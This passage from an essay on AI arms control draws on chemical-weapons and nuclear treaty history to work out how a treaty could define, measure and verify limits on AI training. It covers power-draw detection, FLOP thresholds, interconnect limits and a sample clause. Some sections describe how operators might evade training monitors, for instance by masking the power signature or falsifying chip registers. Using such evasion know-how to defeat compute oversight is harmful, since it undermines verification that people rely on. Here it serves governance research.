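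The practical effect is probably small because, as the Bureau points out, companies in this industry already declare their sites and receive inspectors under the rules for unscheduled organic chemicals. Still, a technical clarification can spread slowly when each state has to write it into its own law. In July 2025, almost sixteen years after the decision, the OPCW used its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) to ask states whether they have implemented the rule and, if not, what is preventing them.

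### Purification and captive use

The 30% limit also exposed a weakness in the division between production and processing. Suppose a reactor makes a Schedule 3 chemical at a concentration of 25%, and equipment in the same plant then purifies it to 95%. Read strictly, the rules exempt the production because the mixture is too dilute, and the purification because it is only processing. The plant could produce hundreds of tonnes of nearly pure chemical without declaring any.

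The Conference closed this gap in October 2003. OPCW's *Understandings Regarding Declarations Under Article VI and Part VII and Part VIII* (2003) provides that, for declarations, the production of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical includes associated steps within the same plant, such as purification. The rule does not change the text of Article II, but it counts as production some steps that the article defines as processing.

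Chemicals that form and are used up inside a process, without anyone removing them, were harder to classify. Chemists call this captive use. Such a chemical has formed through a reaction, so on a literal reading the plant has produced it. But some of these molecules exist for only an instant, and reporting them all would give inspectors little information about weapons. The 2003 decision excluded "transient intermediates", which nobody could isolate even by altering the plant, dismantling it or stopping the process.

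OPCW's *Understanding of the Concept of “Captive Use” in Connection with Declarations* (2004) settled the status of the more stable intermediates for Schedules 2 and 3. An intermediate, by-product or waste product counts as produced if it lasts long enough to be isolated, even if the plant never isolates it in normal operation. The Conference thus added a test of capability to a definition based on process. An operator who has never drawn off the chemical still has to declare it, because a plant that makes a stable precursor inside its pipes might begin diverting it with little warning.

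The Conference extended the same rule to Schedule 1 in 2005, although the Scientific Advisory Board knew of no current example. The OPCW's *Understanding Relating to the Concept of “Captive Use” in Connection with Declarations* (2005) recognised that the rule could cause problems because Schedule 1 has quantity limits. For example, a future medicine might require a process that forms more than 10 kg a year of a Schedule 1 chemical and immediately uses it up. The Conference wrote no exemption for this case, but told the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller governing body, to act by its second regular session after a state asks for a higher limit.

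### Whether fermentation is synthesis

The prohibition extends to toxic chemicals made by microbes or enzymes, since Article II covers toxic chemicals regardless of their origin or method of production. Schedule 1 even includes two natural toxins, ricin from castor beans and saxitoxin from algae-like bacteria and shellfish. It was unclear, however, whether biological production counted under the declaration rule for unscheduled organic chemicals, which applies to sites that have "produced by synthesis" more than the threshold.

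OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, found that states read this phrase differently and so declared different kinds of plant. In the late 1980s the negotiators had concentrated on the processes used to make known chemical weapons, even though industry was already making many chemicals biologically. The report cites an estimate that biological methods would account for about a tenth of chemical production by 2020.

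The working group thought that "produced by synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance. This is simple and does not depend on technology, but it would sweep in breweries. Alcohol is an organic chemical, and beer is roughly 4% alcohol by weight, so a brewery would reach the threshold with

$$\frac{200}{0.04} = 5{,}000 \text{ tonnes of beer},$$

or about five million litres a year. The group accepted that exemptions for producers of alcoholic drinks and biofuels might be justified.

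The full Scientific Advisory Board had endorsed the broad reading in 2012, but its advice did not oblige states to change their practice, and the 2014 report still described the phrase as open to interpretation. The group judged that making scheduled chemicals biologically was harder than making them by conventional chemistry, so the gap in declarations probably mattered little at the time. It also advised the OPCW to study whether someone could convert a biological plant to make chemicals of concern. Whether a plant could be converted would be a better guide to whether it should be declared than the dictionary meaning of "synthesis".

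### Adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1

Novichoks are several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not propose them for the Schedules, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. Because a published list can include only what governments are willing to name in public, the original Schedule 1 omitted the whole group.

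In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the nerve agent. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers. Russia denied any part in the attack and said it had never researched or made such agents.

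Although the agent was omitted from Schedule 1, the general purpose criterion already prohibited its use as a weapon, as Costanzi and Koblentz explain. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, adds that the OPCW's report on Salisbury confirmed the identity of the substance but called it only a toxic chemical. That description was enough for the prohibition to apply. The omission mattered for verification because states did not have to declare facilities that worked with these agents as Schedule 1 facilities.

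Article XV of the Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its lists:

1. A state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who evaluates it.
2. The Executive Council recommends that members adopt or reject it.
3. If no state objects within 90 days, the recommendation becomes final.
4. If a state objects, the Conference decides.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members.

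In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks, nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union, to the convention's schedules. Russia responded in November with a five-part proposal that included some of the same agents and two families of carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the American military had studied during the Cold War.

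In January 2019 the Council recommended the joint proposal by consensus. In February it did not recommend the Russian one, because members disagreed over the fifth part. The OPCW's staff had concluded that the chemicals in that part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the joint proposal within the 90 days, which sent both texts to the Conference. Russia dropped the fifth part in September, and on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. This was the first change to the Schedules, and it took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

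Even then the Convention did not specify when states had to declare facilities already working with the new chemicals. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) used existing rules to set a deadline of 2 October 2020. States did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say the first Novichoks were developed. If it finished before June 2020, it did not have to declare the site under the new entries.

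The new entries also left a gap, because three of them cover families but one covers a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz urged members to add that compound's whole family to stop anyone from switching to a close relative. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that appears to have been one of these unlisted relatives. The prohibition still applied to it, but the list was out of date within three months.

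### Law enforcement and drugs that act on the brain

Police forces use tear gas, so the Convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. Article I forbids the use of these agents as a method of warfare. Whether it is lawful to use a given canister of tear gas therefore depends only on the purpose.

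The word "including" suggests that law enforcement is broader than riot control. It was unclear whether police could also spray stronger drugs, such as anaesthetics, to knock people out. In 2002, Russian forces pumped such a drug into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Diplomats long called these drugs "incapacitants". CBW Events (2019) recounts that Australia thought this word was limiting the debate and in 2014 introduced the term "CNS-acting chemicals", meaning chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

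On 1 December 2021, on the Executive Council's recommendation, the Conference decided that spraying central nervous system-acting chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The decision relies on the requirement that types and quantities fit the purpose. The Scientific Advisory Board had explained that these drugs differ from riot control agents because their effects are not usually confined to temporary irritation. As aerosols, they can also have a very low margin of safety. The dose spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the user needs the drug to work fast, so an amount that sedates one person may kill another.

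The Conference's decision narrowed an exception without amending the treaty or listing any drug. Because the decision refers to an effect on the body and a method of delivery, it also covers drugs that do not yet exist. It does not address delivery by injection or other permitted purposes, such as medicine. The Conference based its understanding on current science and asked the Scientific Advisory Board to keep the subject under review, so a safer aerosol could reopen the question.

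### Whether anyone can inspect a purpose

The obvious criticism of the general purpose criterion is that inspectors cannot see what a state intends. The same difficulty prolonged the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. A government with a store of toxic chemicals can always say they are for industry. In practice, inspectors spend much of their effort on listed chemicals, but Kelle stresses that a list can only partly implement such a general prohibition.

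Quantities and plant design are evidence of purpose, and the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention wrote both into the text. Article II's definition of a chemical weapons production facility, for example, covers filling plants as well as equipment designed, built or used since 1946 for the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other chemical that is useful in weapons and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year. The definition excludes equipment that can make less than 1 tonne, and declared plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product amounting to no more than 3% of output. The Convention also defines "production capacity", normally as the output the plant has demonstrated in test runs. An inspector who applies these rules looks mostly at equipment, material flows and records.

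According to *The Science of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024), the skills inspectors need include understanding what a plant's equipment and workflow indicate about the chemicals it makes. For example, a company that really makes a mild pesticide has little reason to pay for the sealed rooms and air filtration that workers would need around nerve agent. Such evidence can't prove intent, but it can make the innocent explanation implausible. The criterion's wording also lets inspectors count a mismatch in type or quantity against the owner.

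The reply is weaker for chemicals with large legitimate markets. A plant that makes thousands of tonnes of phosgene for plastics could in principle divert enough for weapons without making its output look suspicious. Inspectors would have to trace where the phosgene went, but the declaration threshold for Schedule 3 is based only on how much a site produced.

The general purpose criterion is weakest for very small amounts. The agent that killed Dawn Sturgess fitted in a perfume bottle, and a laboratory may make up to 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine without declaring it. At that scale, quantity and plant design are little evidence of purpose, and the first clear evidence may be a poisoning. Kelle suggests that OPCW members consider new tools for dealing with attacks on individuals, and that they reaffirm and clarify the criterion.

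## Which drafting techniques work for AI training

Each of these treaty definitions relied on a property of the thing it limited. Bombers are large and stand outdoors, the other side can track missile tests by radar, and uranium's enrichment level can be measured from a sample. A drafting technique will work for AI training only if training has the same property or drafters can find a substitute.

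### Weight change as a physical process

Inspectors can apply the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of production because a chemical reaction leaves a new substance in a tank, a pipe or a waste stream. A change in a model's weights is at least as definite as a chemical reaction, since the numbers stored after a job either match the earlier ones or don't. But a chip keeps no trace of the work once other data has overwritten its memory, so an inspector has to observe the change as it happens or rely on a record.

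One possible record is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory, and estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. If a chip served one model for a month, the hash of that model's weights should stay the same all month.

The other option is to monitor what the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp explain why the optimiser update stands out in a chip's power draw. Memory speed probably limits this step, so it draws less power than the arithmetic before it. They recorded the power draw of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI work, so their result does not depend on a single model.

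A sensor can also work from further away. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Inference has no such shared cycle because users' requests start and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a site's power draw and tests a program for detecting this cycle. The program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power swings at each frequency in each piece. It then searches for a strong frequency that persists across pieces and drifts only slowly.

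At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the program caught at least 96% of the training runs that operators were not trying to hide, and it needed only two meter readings a second. However, the data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. The program detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can also set it off.

These sensors detect the pattern of arithmetic that normally accompanies a weight change. Kimpson found that they also raised an alarm throughout a run that discarded every update and so left the weights unchanged. A treaty could still define training by weight change and use the sensors to decide where to look more closely, much as chemical inspectors treat a plant's equipment as evidence of what it makes.

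### The inference inside reinforcement learning

The weight-change test is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model has to write answers before the training process can score them. Developers call these answers rollouts. Measurements of how much of the work goes into rollouts appear in *History Rhymes* (2025), *SortedRL* (2026) and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), which all propose ways to make this kind of training more efficient, and in a survey by Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The share depends heavily on how long the answers are:

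| Source | What the model was doing | Share spent on rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and Assuncao | Ordinary answers | 49% of time |
| Gholipour and Assuncao | Answers with long reasoning | 58% of time |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Answers from a small model with 1.5 billion weights | At least 50% of time |
| *SortedRL* | Answers of up to 16,000 word fragments | Up to 70% of computing resources |
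| *History Rhymes* | Code and mathematics, up to 16,000 fragments | 84% and 91% of time |
| *History Rhymes* | Limit of 32,000 fragments or more | Over 95% of time |

In an extreme case, *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) reports a training step of about 413 seconds, of which the weight update took about 10. Writing and judging answers took nearly all the rest.

Shares of time overstate the shares of arithmetic, though. Memory speed limits the writing of answers, so the chips do fewer operations per second during rollouts than during updates. By the rule of thumb in the European guidelines, a model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ operations to write one word fragment and $6N$ to train on it. If it writes $T$ fragments and trains on each of them once, the rollouts account for

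$$\frac{2NT}{2NT + 6NT} = 25\%$$

of the FLOP, even if they take up most of the time. The share rises if the developer discards many answers or uses another large model to judge them.

A definition that counted only the operations that change weights would miss at least a quarter of an ordinary reinforcement learning run, and sometimes far more. Drafters could avoid this by counting the rollouts used to compute an update as part of training. Similarly, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention decided in 2003 that the production of a scheduled chemical includes purification in the same plant.

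Detection is also less certain for reinforcement learning. According to *SortedRL*, a single round of rollouts for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, so a monitor may have to watch for that long before an update occurs. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded fine-tuning, and Kimpson used a small model with 168 million weights. Neither study included reinforcement learning, so their detection rates may not apply to it.

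### Features that limit training and features that label it

SALT II's functionally related observable differences (FRODs) depended on large external parts of an aircraft, but a weight update changes nothing visible outside a building. Arms control has also had to distinguish between objects that look the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the externally identical SS-25. The missiles had different warhead configurations, a functional difference that inspectors needed a neutron detector at close range to observe.

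Scher and Thiergart list many features that might separate training from inference and rate how feasible each would be to use:

| Feature | Relation to training | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Limit it | High, one to two years |
| Chips made only for inference | Limit it, if the design really prevents training | Medium, one to four years |
| Power draw | Indicates it | Medium, under a year |
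| Number of chips in one job | Indicates it | Low |
| Number format | Indicates it unreliably | Low |

Slow connections are the closest equivalent to a FROD. The operator would arrange the chips in small groups, or pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the wiring with cameras and visits, without seeing what the chips compute. This works because pods that serve users need to pass each other only text, while pods that train one model together have to share their gradients, the numbers that tell the optimiser how to adjust each weight. For a model with 100 billion weights and 16 bits per gradient, sending one full set over a link of one megabit per second, the example Scher and Thiergart give, would take

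$$\frac{10^{11} \times 16}{10^{6}} = 1.6 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or more than 18 days. An answer of 1,000 word fragments, at around 20 bits each, would cross the same link in a fiftieth of a second. Even at 25 gigabits per second, the speed at which the draft by Scher and colleagues treats machines as one cluster, sharing the gradients would take about a minute, compared with the roughly one-second cycle of an ordinary large run. Few bomber modifications separated the permitted use from the forbidden one so widely. However, methods that reduce this traffic could narrow the difference considerably.

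Cluster size and memory also limit training. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can run on a cluster of a few. Memory matters because a chip that trains a model has to hold gradients and the optimiser's records as well as the weights. Neither feature alone shows whether a site is training models. A popular chatbot needs a huge number of chips in total, so a large site might be training models or running them, but a site divided into small, isolated clusters is poorly suited to a large training run.

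The beat in a site's power draw does not limit training, but removing it makes training much less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding the beat, and only one, in an extreme form, defeated their detection program. In small-scale tests, training that way took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result, and a full day of observation was still enough to detect at least 87% of such runs. The beat is therefore better evidence than a painted marking, which an owner can leave off without losing anything.

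Registering a cluster as inference-only would merely label it, as the strakelets did on the American B-52s. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could probably falsify a simple register of chip uses. Such a register still helps inspectors find their way around an honest operator's site, but an inference-only entry should not exempt a cluster from monitoring.

### Thresholds in FLOP

A laboratory can measure a sample's enrichment level without any records, but inspectors need logs or continuous monitoring to measure training compute. A finished model's file shows how many weights the model has, but not how many operations were used to set them. Power meters alone are not enough. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that readings of power draw constrain the total amount of computation only weakly.

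However, inspectors can test records. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the developer saves copies of the weights from different points in a training run, together with the data and settings. Inspectors then repeat a few short segments of the run in a data centre that both sides trust and check that the resulting weights match the saved copies. This needs much less compute than the original run. If the method worked, it would confirm the data and the model's design as well as the amount of training. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop.

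The other difference from uranium is that the relation between FLOP and capability changes. The physics that made 20% a reasonable line in 1954 is still the same, but developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a run at the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP will match what takes $10^{26}$ today after

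$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

Estimates of $g$ vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The essay also derives a figure of 2.23, for runs of about $10^{23}$ FLOP, from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these figures, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimates an improvement of 3.22 times a year, which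 it notes is close to the rate for pre-training.

| Source | Yearly factor $g$ | Years until $10^{24}$ FLOP matches today's $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as calculated by Epoch AI | 2.23 | 5.7 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.22 | 3.9 |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 60 | 1.1 |

The range is so wide partly because developers often don't publish their training compute and models quickly reach the top scores on any one test. Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift an estimate nearly tenfold.

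A treaty that caps training runs might also slow the algorithmic progress it has to keep up with. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that most of the measured gains came from a few changes that help large runs much more than small ones. A modern network was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If this holds at larger scales, part of the apparent progress came from developers scaling up, and a cap would remove some of it. But the experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the results to 100,000 times that scale. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress came from better training data, including data generated by stronger models, and a cap would not remove data that already exists.

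Even the lowest of these rates would weaken a fixed threshold within the life of a typical arms control treaty. SALT II was planned to last about six and a half years. Over that period, a decline by a factor of 2.23 a year would reduce the compute needed for a given capability about 180-fold. A threshold in FLOP is therefore workable only with a procedure for lowering it, and perhaps also with limits on research. Even then, Barnett argues, limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

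### Type rules and presumptions

SALT II's type rule for missiles worked because the tests were visible and missiles of one type were nearly alike. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so a test of one holds for every unmodified copy. But a rival can't see a developer test a model, and by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the training that the agreement was meant to prevent has already happened.

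A type rule is more useful for hardware. A treaty could treat any cluster above a certain size as able to train, whatever its owner uses it for. The draft by Scher and colleagues does this with a limit of 16 H100s. The rule is simple to apply because it depends on the number and wiring of the chips. But overcounting would do far more harm than it did under SALT II, where a country lost only places under a ceiling. A treaty that banned every cluster able to train would also ban most commercial use of AI.

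The presumption must therefore be rebuttable, like the one for bombers, and the owner needs a practical way to rebut it. Kimpson suggests requiring operators to declare every kind of work their chips do, so that any undeclared work counts as an anomaly. The monitor in that study raised an alarm at anything unlike its recordings of permitted work, including ordinary non-AI computing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself establish a violation.

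Declaring every permitted task takes a lot of work. When Kimpson left one such task, reading users' prompts, out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. In a separate check, a monitor using recordings from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A company that serves dozens of models would have to record each of them, probably several times.

Large sites could also produce many false alarms. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip, so a site with 10,000 such monitors would have about 1,100 an hour if the rate held. A large training run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could reasonably wait for alarms on several chips together, but nobody has measured how well that works.

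Some presumptions need no sensors because they rest on a refusal to cooperate with verification, and inspectors can always tell whether an operator has let them in. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat such a refusal as a sign of a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also make the refusal itself a violation.

### Purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test works because most toxic chemicals have a few recognised uses, and each use calls for certain types and quantities. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of uses. The same weights may help one person write a vaccine study and another plan an attack, and the size of the training run doesn't show which use the developer intended.

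A purpose-based definition works better for narrow models. A hospital that trains a model to read X-rays needs medical images and a modest amount of compute. If it trained on a large part of the public internet, the type of data would not fit the stated purpose, and if the run took $10^{24}$ FLOP, the amount of compute would not fit either. A treaty could exempt narrow models and require developers to show that they qualify. Inspectors would have to see the training data or repeat parts of the run, so the exemption would suit developers willing to allow that.

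Rules about subject matter are easier to enforce than rules about intent. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a program that screens a model's conversations. It could enforce a ban on anything about cybersecurity fairly easily, but a ban on only offensive cyber operations would require a more sophisticated program. The simpler rule would also block much legitimate defensive work. The Convention's members made a similar choice when they restricted the spraying of drugs that act on the central nervous system, regardless of what a police force intends.

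However an agreement defines training, someone still has to judge whether the rule serves its aim. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might confirm that a training run stayed below a given number of operations without showing that the resulting model is safe. Drafters can use the agreement's purpose to choose thresholds and interpret hard cases, as the Convention's members have done, while inspectors check quantities and processes.

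### Converting chips and deleting models

START's conversion rules suited a small number of aircraft that owners modified at declared facilities and then left in place for inspection. Large data centres are also few and fixed, but each holds far more chips than there were aircraft. The largest in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

An operator could convert a site for inference by rewiring it into pods, but could also wire it back. The dispute over the B-52s showed that a treaty should specify how hard a conversion must be to reverse, and for AI the forbidden activity could follow very quickly. If the largest site ran all its chips together at half their rated speed, it would reach the draft's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in

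$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.5 \times 10^{6} \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.5} \approx 1{,}350 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 22 minutes. Nearly all the warning would have to come from the rewiring. Replacing the cables of a site that size would take a large crew a long time, and cameras could record it, but a smaller part of the site would be enough. At the same speed, 10,000 chips would need about two and a half days. A conversion standard could therefore set a minimum time for reconnecting a given number of chips, based on how quickly inspectors can respond.

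Chips that can't train would be harder to convert back. Scher and Thiergart doubt that all of today's inference chips are incapable of training, but the claim might be more convincing for a future chip if, for example, its circuits fixed the order of operations in a way that ruled out training. The maker would have to build this in from the start, so it would not help with chips already in use.

Physical disconnection is much easier to verify than any of this. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips stacked on a table instead of mounted in server racks are plainly not running. But the owner can't use them at all, so Barnett treats powering chips down as a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring.

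No comparable procedure exists for a trained model, because deleting a model, unlike cutting up a bomber, leaves nothing to show a rival. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a copy works as well as the original. Barnett concludes that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted a model even if it had. Conversion procedures are useful for chips, but an agreement that relied on them for models would require evidence that states might be unable to provide.

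### Lists that members can amend

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists changed slowly. The Novichok entries, for example, took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. The convention could work despite such delays because the general purpose criterion covered unlisted poisons and new types of chemical weapon appeared rarely.

AI methods change much faster. If a reduction in a FLOP threshold also took 27 months, the compute needed for a given capability would meanwhile fall by a factor of

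$$3^{2.25} \approx 12 \quad \text{or} \quad 10^{2.25} \approx 178,$$

depending on whether the yearly factor is 3 or 10. The Convention's procedure is probably too slow for thresholds, then, but it might suit a list of approved number formats or exempt types of model. The emergency procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues is much faster, but it gives up some of the protection that a slow procedure offers to a member in the minority.

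Whether the list names what is permitted or what is forbidden also matters. Scher and Thiergart consider both options for the software on AI chips. An international authority might certify specific tasks, such as inference with a particular model on a particular server, and the chips would run only those. They rate this as medium in feasibility, with a timeline of two to five years. They rate blocking the backward pass, which is essential to ordinary training, as low in feasibility and possibly impossible, because its mathematics resembles that of many permitted operations. A list of permitted tasks also excludes new techniques automatically, whereas a list of forbidden tasks has to be updated to cover them. But even harmless innovations would then need approval, so a list of permitted tasks makes most sense for the largest clusters.

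### The objection that AI is too entangled to limit

All of these techniques assume that states can separate the limited activity from the permitted one without undue burden. The main theoretical challenge to this assumption is a political science paper, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). It argues that arms control depends on how a technology affects the information inspectors need and what states reveal by providing it. The paper does not claim that dual use alone rules out arms control, and states have agreed limits on many things with civilian uses, including reactors, rockets and ships.

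The problem is worst when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and closely mixed. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely to detect a violation. If the uses are also mixed, a close look exposes military plans or trade secrets unrelated to the treaty. A state may then find that any inspection thorough enough to reassure its rival would reveal more than it is willing to share.

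AI training seems to fit this description, since it shares chips and buildings with inference and involves closely guarded code and weights. Even the sensors can reveal sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have recovered the structure and weights of models from chips' physical signals, and that others have reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's internal routing.

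*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects further objections to the comparison. Critics argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Fujimoto and Benz, who support arms control for military AI, argue that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that experts could check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens.

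The sensor research partly answers the point about telling uses apart. Fujimoto and Benz are right about harm, which a meter can't measure. But a treaty that limits training needs to detect an activity, and a power probe physically measures that activity. It is still uncertain whether the results will hold for many chips, real data centres and reinforcement learning.

Drafters can also reduce what inspectors learn. The program that Kimpson and colleagues tested needs only a meter outside the chips that takes two readings a second, which probably reveals far less about a model than a probe that takes ten million. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so the parties could agree to cap the sensors' sampling rate. They could also reduce the mixing by keeping AI chips away from military sites and unrelated computers. These measures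 ease the trade-off that Vaynman and Volpe describe but don't remove it.

The criticism that AI is digital applies to models more than to chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that advanced chips, like nuclear material, have both civilian and military uses, need large investments, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain. Private ownership is not new to arms control either, since the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates a largely private industry. The same work quotes Baker's view that, "with certain preparations", the challenges of verification would fall to levels that nuclear arms control has managed. However, Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of verification, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, and expect that the technical ones will remain possible to circumvent until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes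 and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be against a determined state.

Hatz replies to the critics differently, arguing that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because drafters can learn from finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For example, enrichment-style thresholds do not stay fixed when applied to AI, which gives drafters a reason to include an adjustment procedure in the first version of a treaty, before anyone knows how much adjustment it will need.

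The speed of change is the hardest criticism to answer. The nuclear non-proliferation system took decades to build and still has gaps, while the estimates above suggest that a threshold could become mostly ineffective within a few years. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since states cannot make researchers forget a better method. New methods could also blur the line between training and inference, and drafters would then have to change the definition as well as the threshold.

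## A sample definition applied to borderline cases

The clause below is illustrative and has not been negotiated. It combines the drafting techniques that seem usable for AI training, so that applying it to real cases will show its weak points.

### A sample clause

| Part | Illustrative text | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | "Training" means any computation that changes a model's weights by optimisation, whatever the method. Optimisation means that a measured error or score guides the change. A model's weights include those of any add-on that runs with it. | Chemical Weapons Convention: "production" as formation through a chemical reaction, and precursors "by whatever method" |
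| 2. Count | The size of a run includes all operations that compute the changes, and all operations by which the operator, or anyone acting for it, generates or scores outputs for the run to learn from. | Chemical Weapons Convention: the 2003 decision that production includes purification |
| 3. Tiers | A run above $10^{22}$ FLOP needs approval. No party may allow a run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, or above $10^{23}$ FLOP if the model existed before this agreement. | Uranium rules: the 20% line. Chemical Weapons Convention: separate levels for declaration and inspection |
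| 4. Linked runs | A run that starts from or merges the weights of earlier runs takes on their operations, except for training that ended before this agreement. | Chemical Weapons Convention: adding up the output of all plants on a site |
| 5. Presumption | If a facility could perform $10^{24}$ FLOP of training within 90 days, other parties may presume that it does so until the operator shows otherwise through agreed wiring or monitoring. | SALT II: a bomber counts unless visible differences show that it cannot do the job |
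| 6. Exceptions | Paragraph 3 does not cover (a) models for one listed use, such as medical imaging, (b) conversion to lower precision that only reproduces a model's existing outputs, or (c) updates that adapt a model to one user and stay on that user's device. The data and the amount of computation must fit the stated purpose. | Chemical Weapons Convention: the general purpose criterion |
| 7. Annex | An annex lists thresholds, number formats and excepted uses. Changes that the technical body proposes take effect unless a party objects within 90 days. | Chemical Weapons Convention: the procedure for amending the Schedules |

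The thresholds, which come from the draft by Scher and colleagues, are strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. The four that set thresholds would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. With a limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the clause would prohibit none of the activities tested below.

Paragraph 4 covers weights carried from one training run to the next, as well as merging, in which a developer averages separately trained copies of a model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that merging two such runs improved a model with 32 billion weights. The paragraph excludes training from before the agreement because otherwise nobody could fine-tune the larger open models. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released openly, took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, 38 times the ceiling.

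The presumption in paragraph 5 applies to fairly small sites. If an H100 uses 8-bit arithmetic at half its rated speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, the number of chips that can reach the ceiling in 90 days is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 7.78 \times 10^{6}} \approx 130.$$

Five leading developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, based on the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Roughly half of OpenAI's computing power that year went to inference, so the presumption would apply to a great deal of ordinary use.

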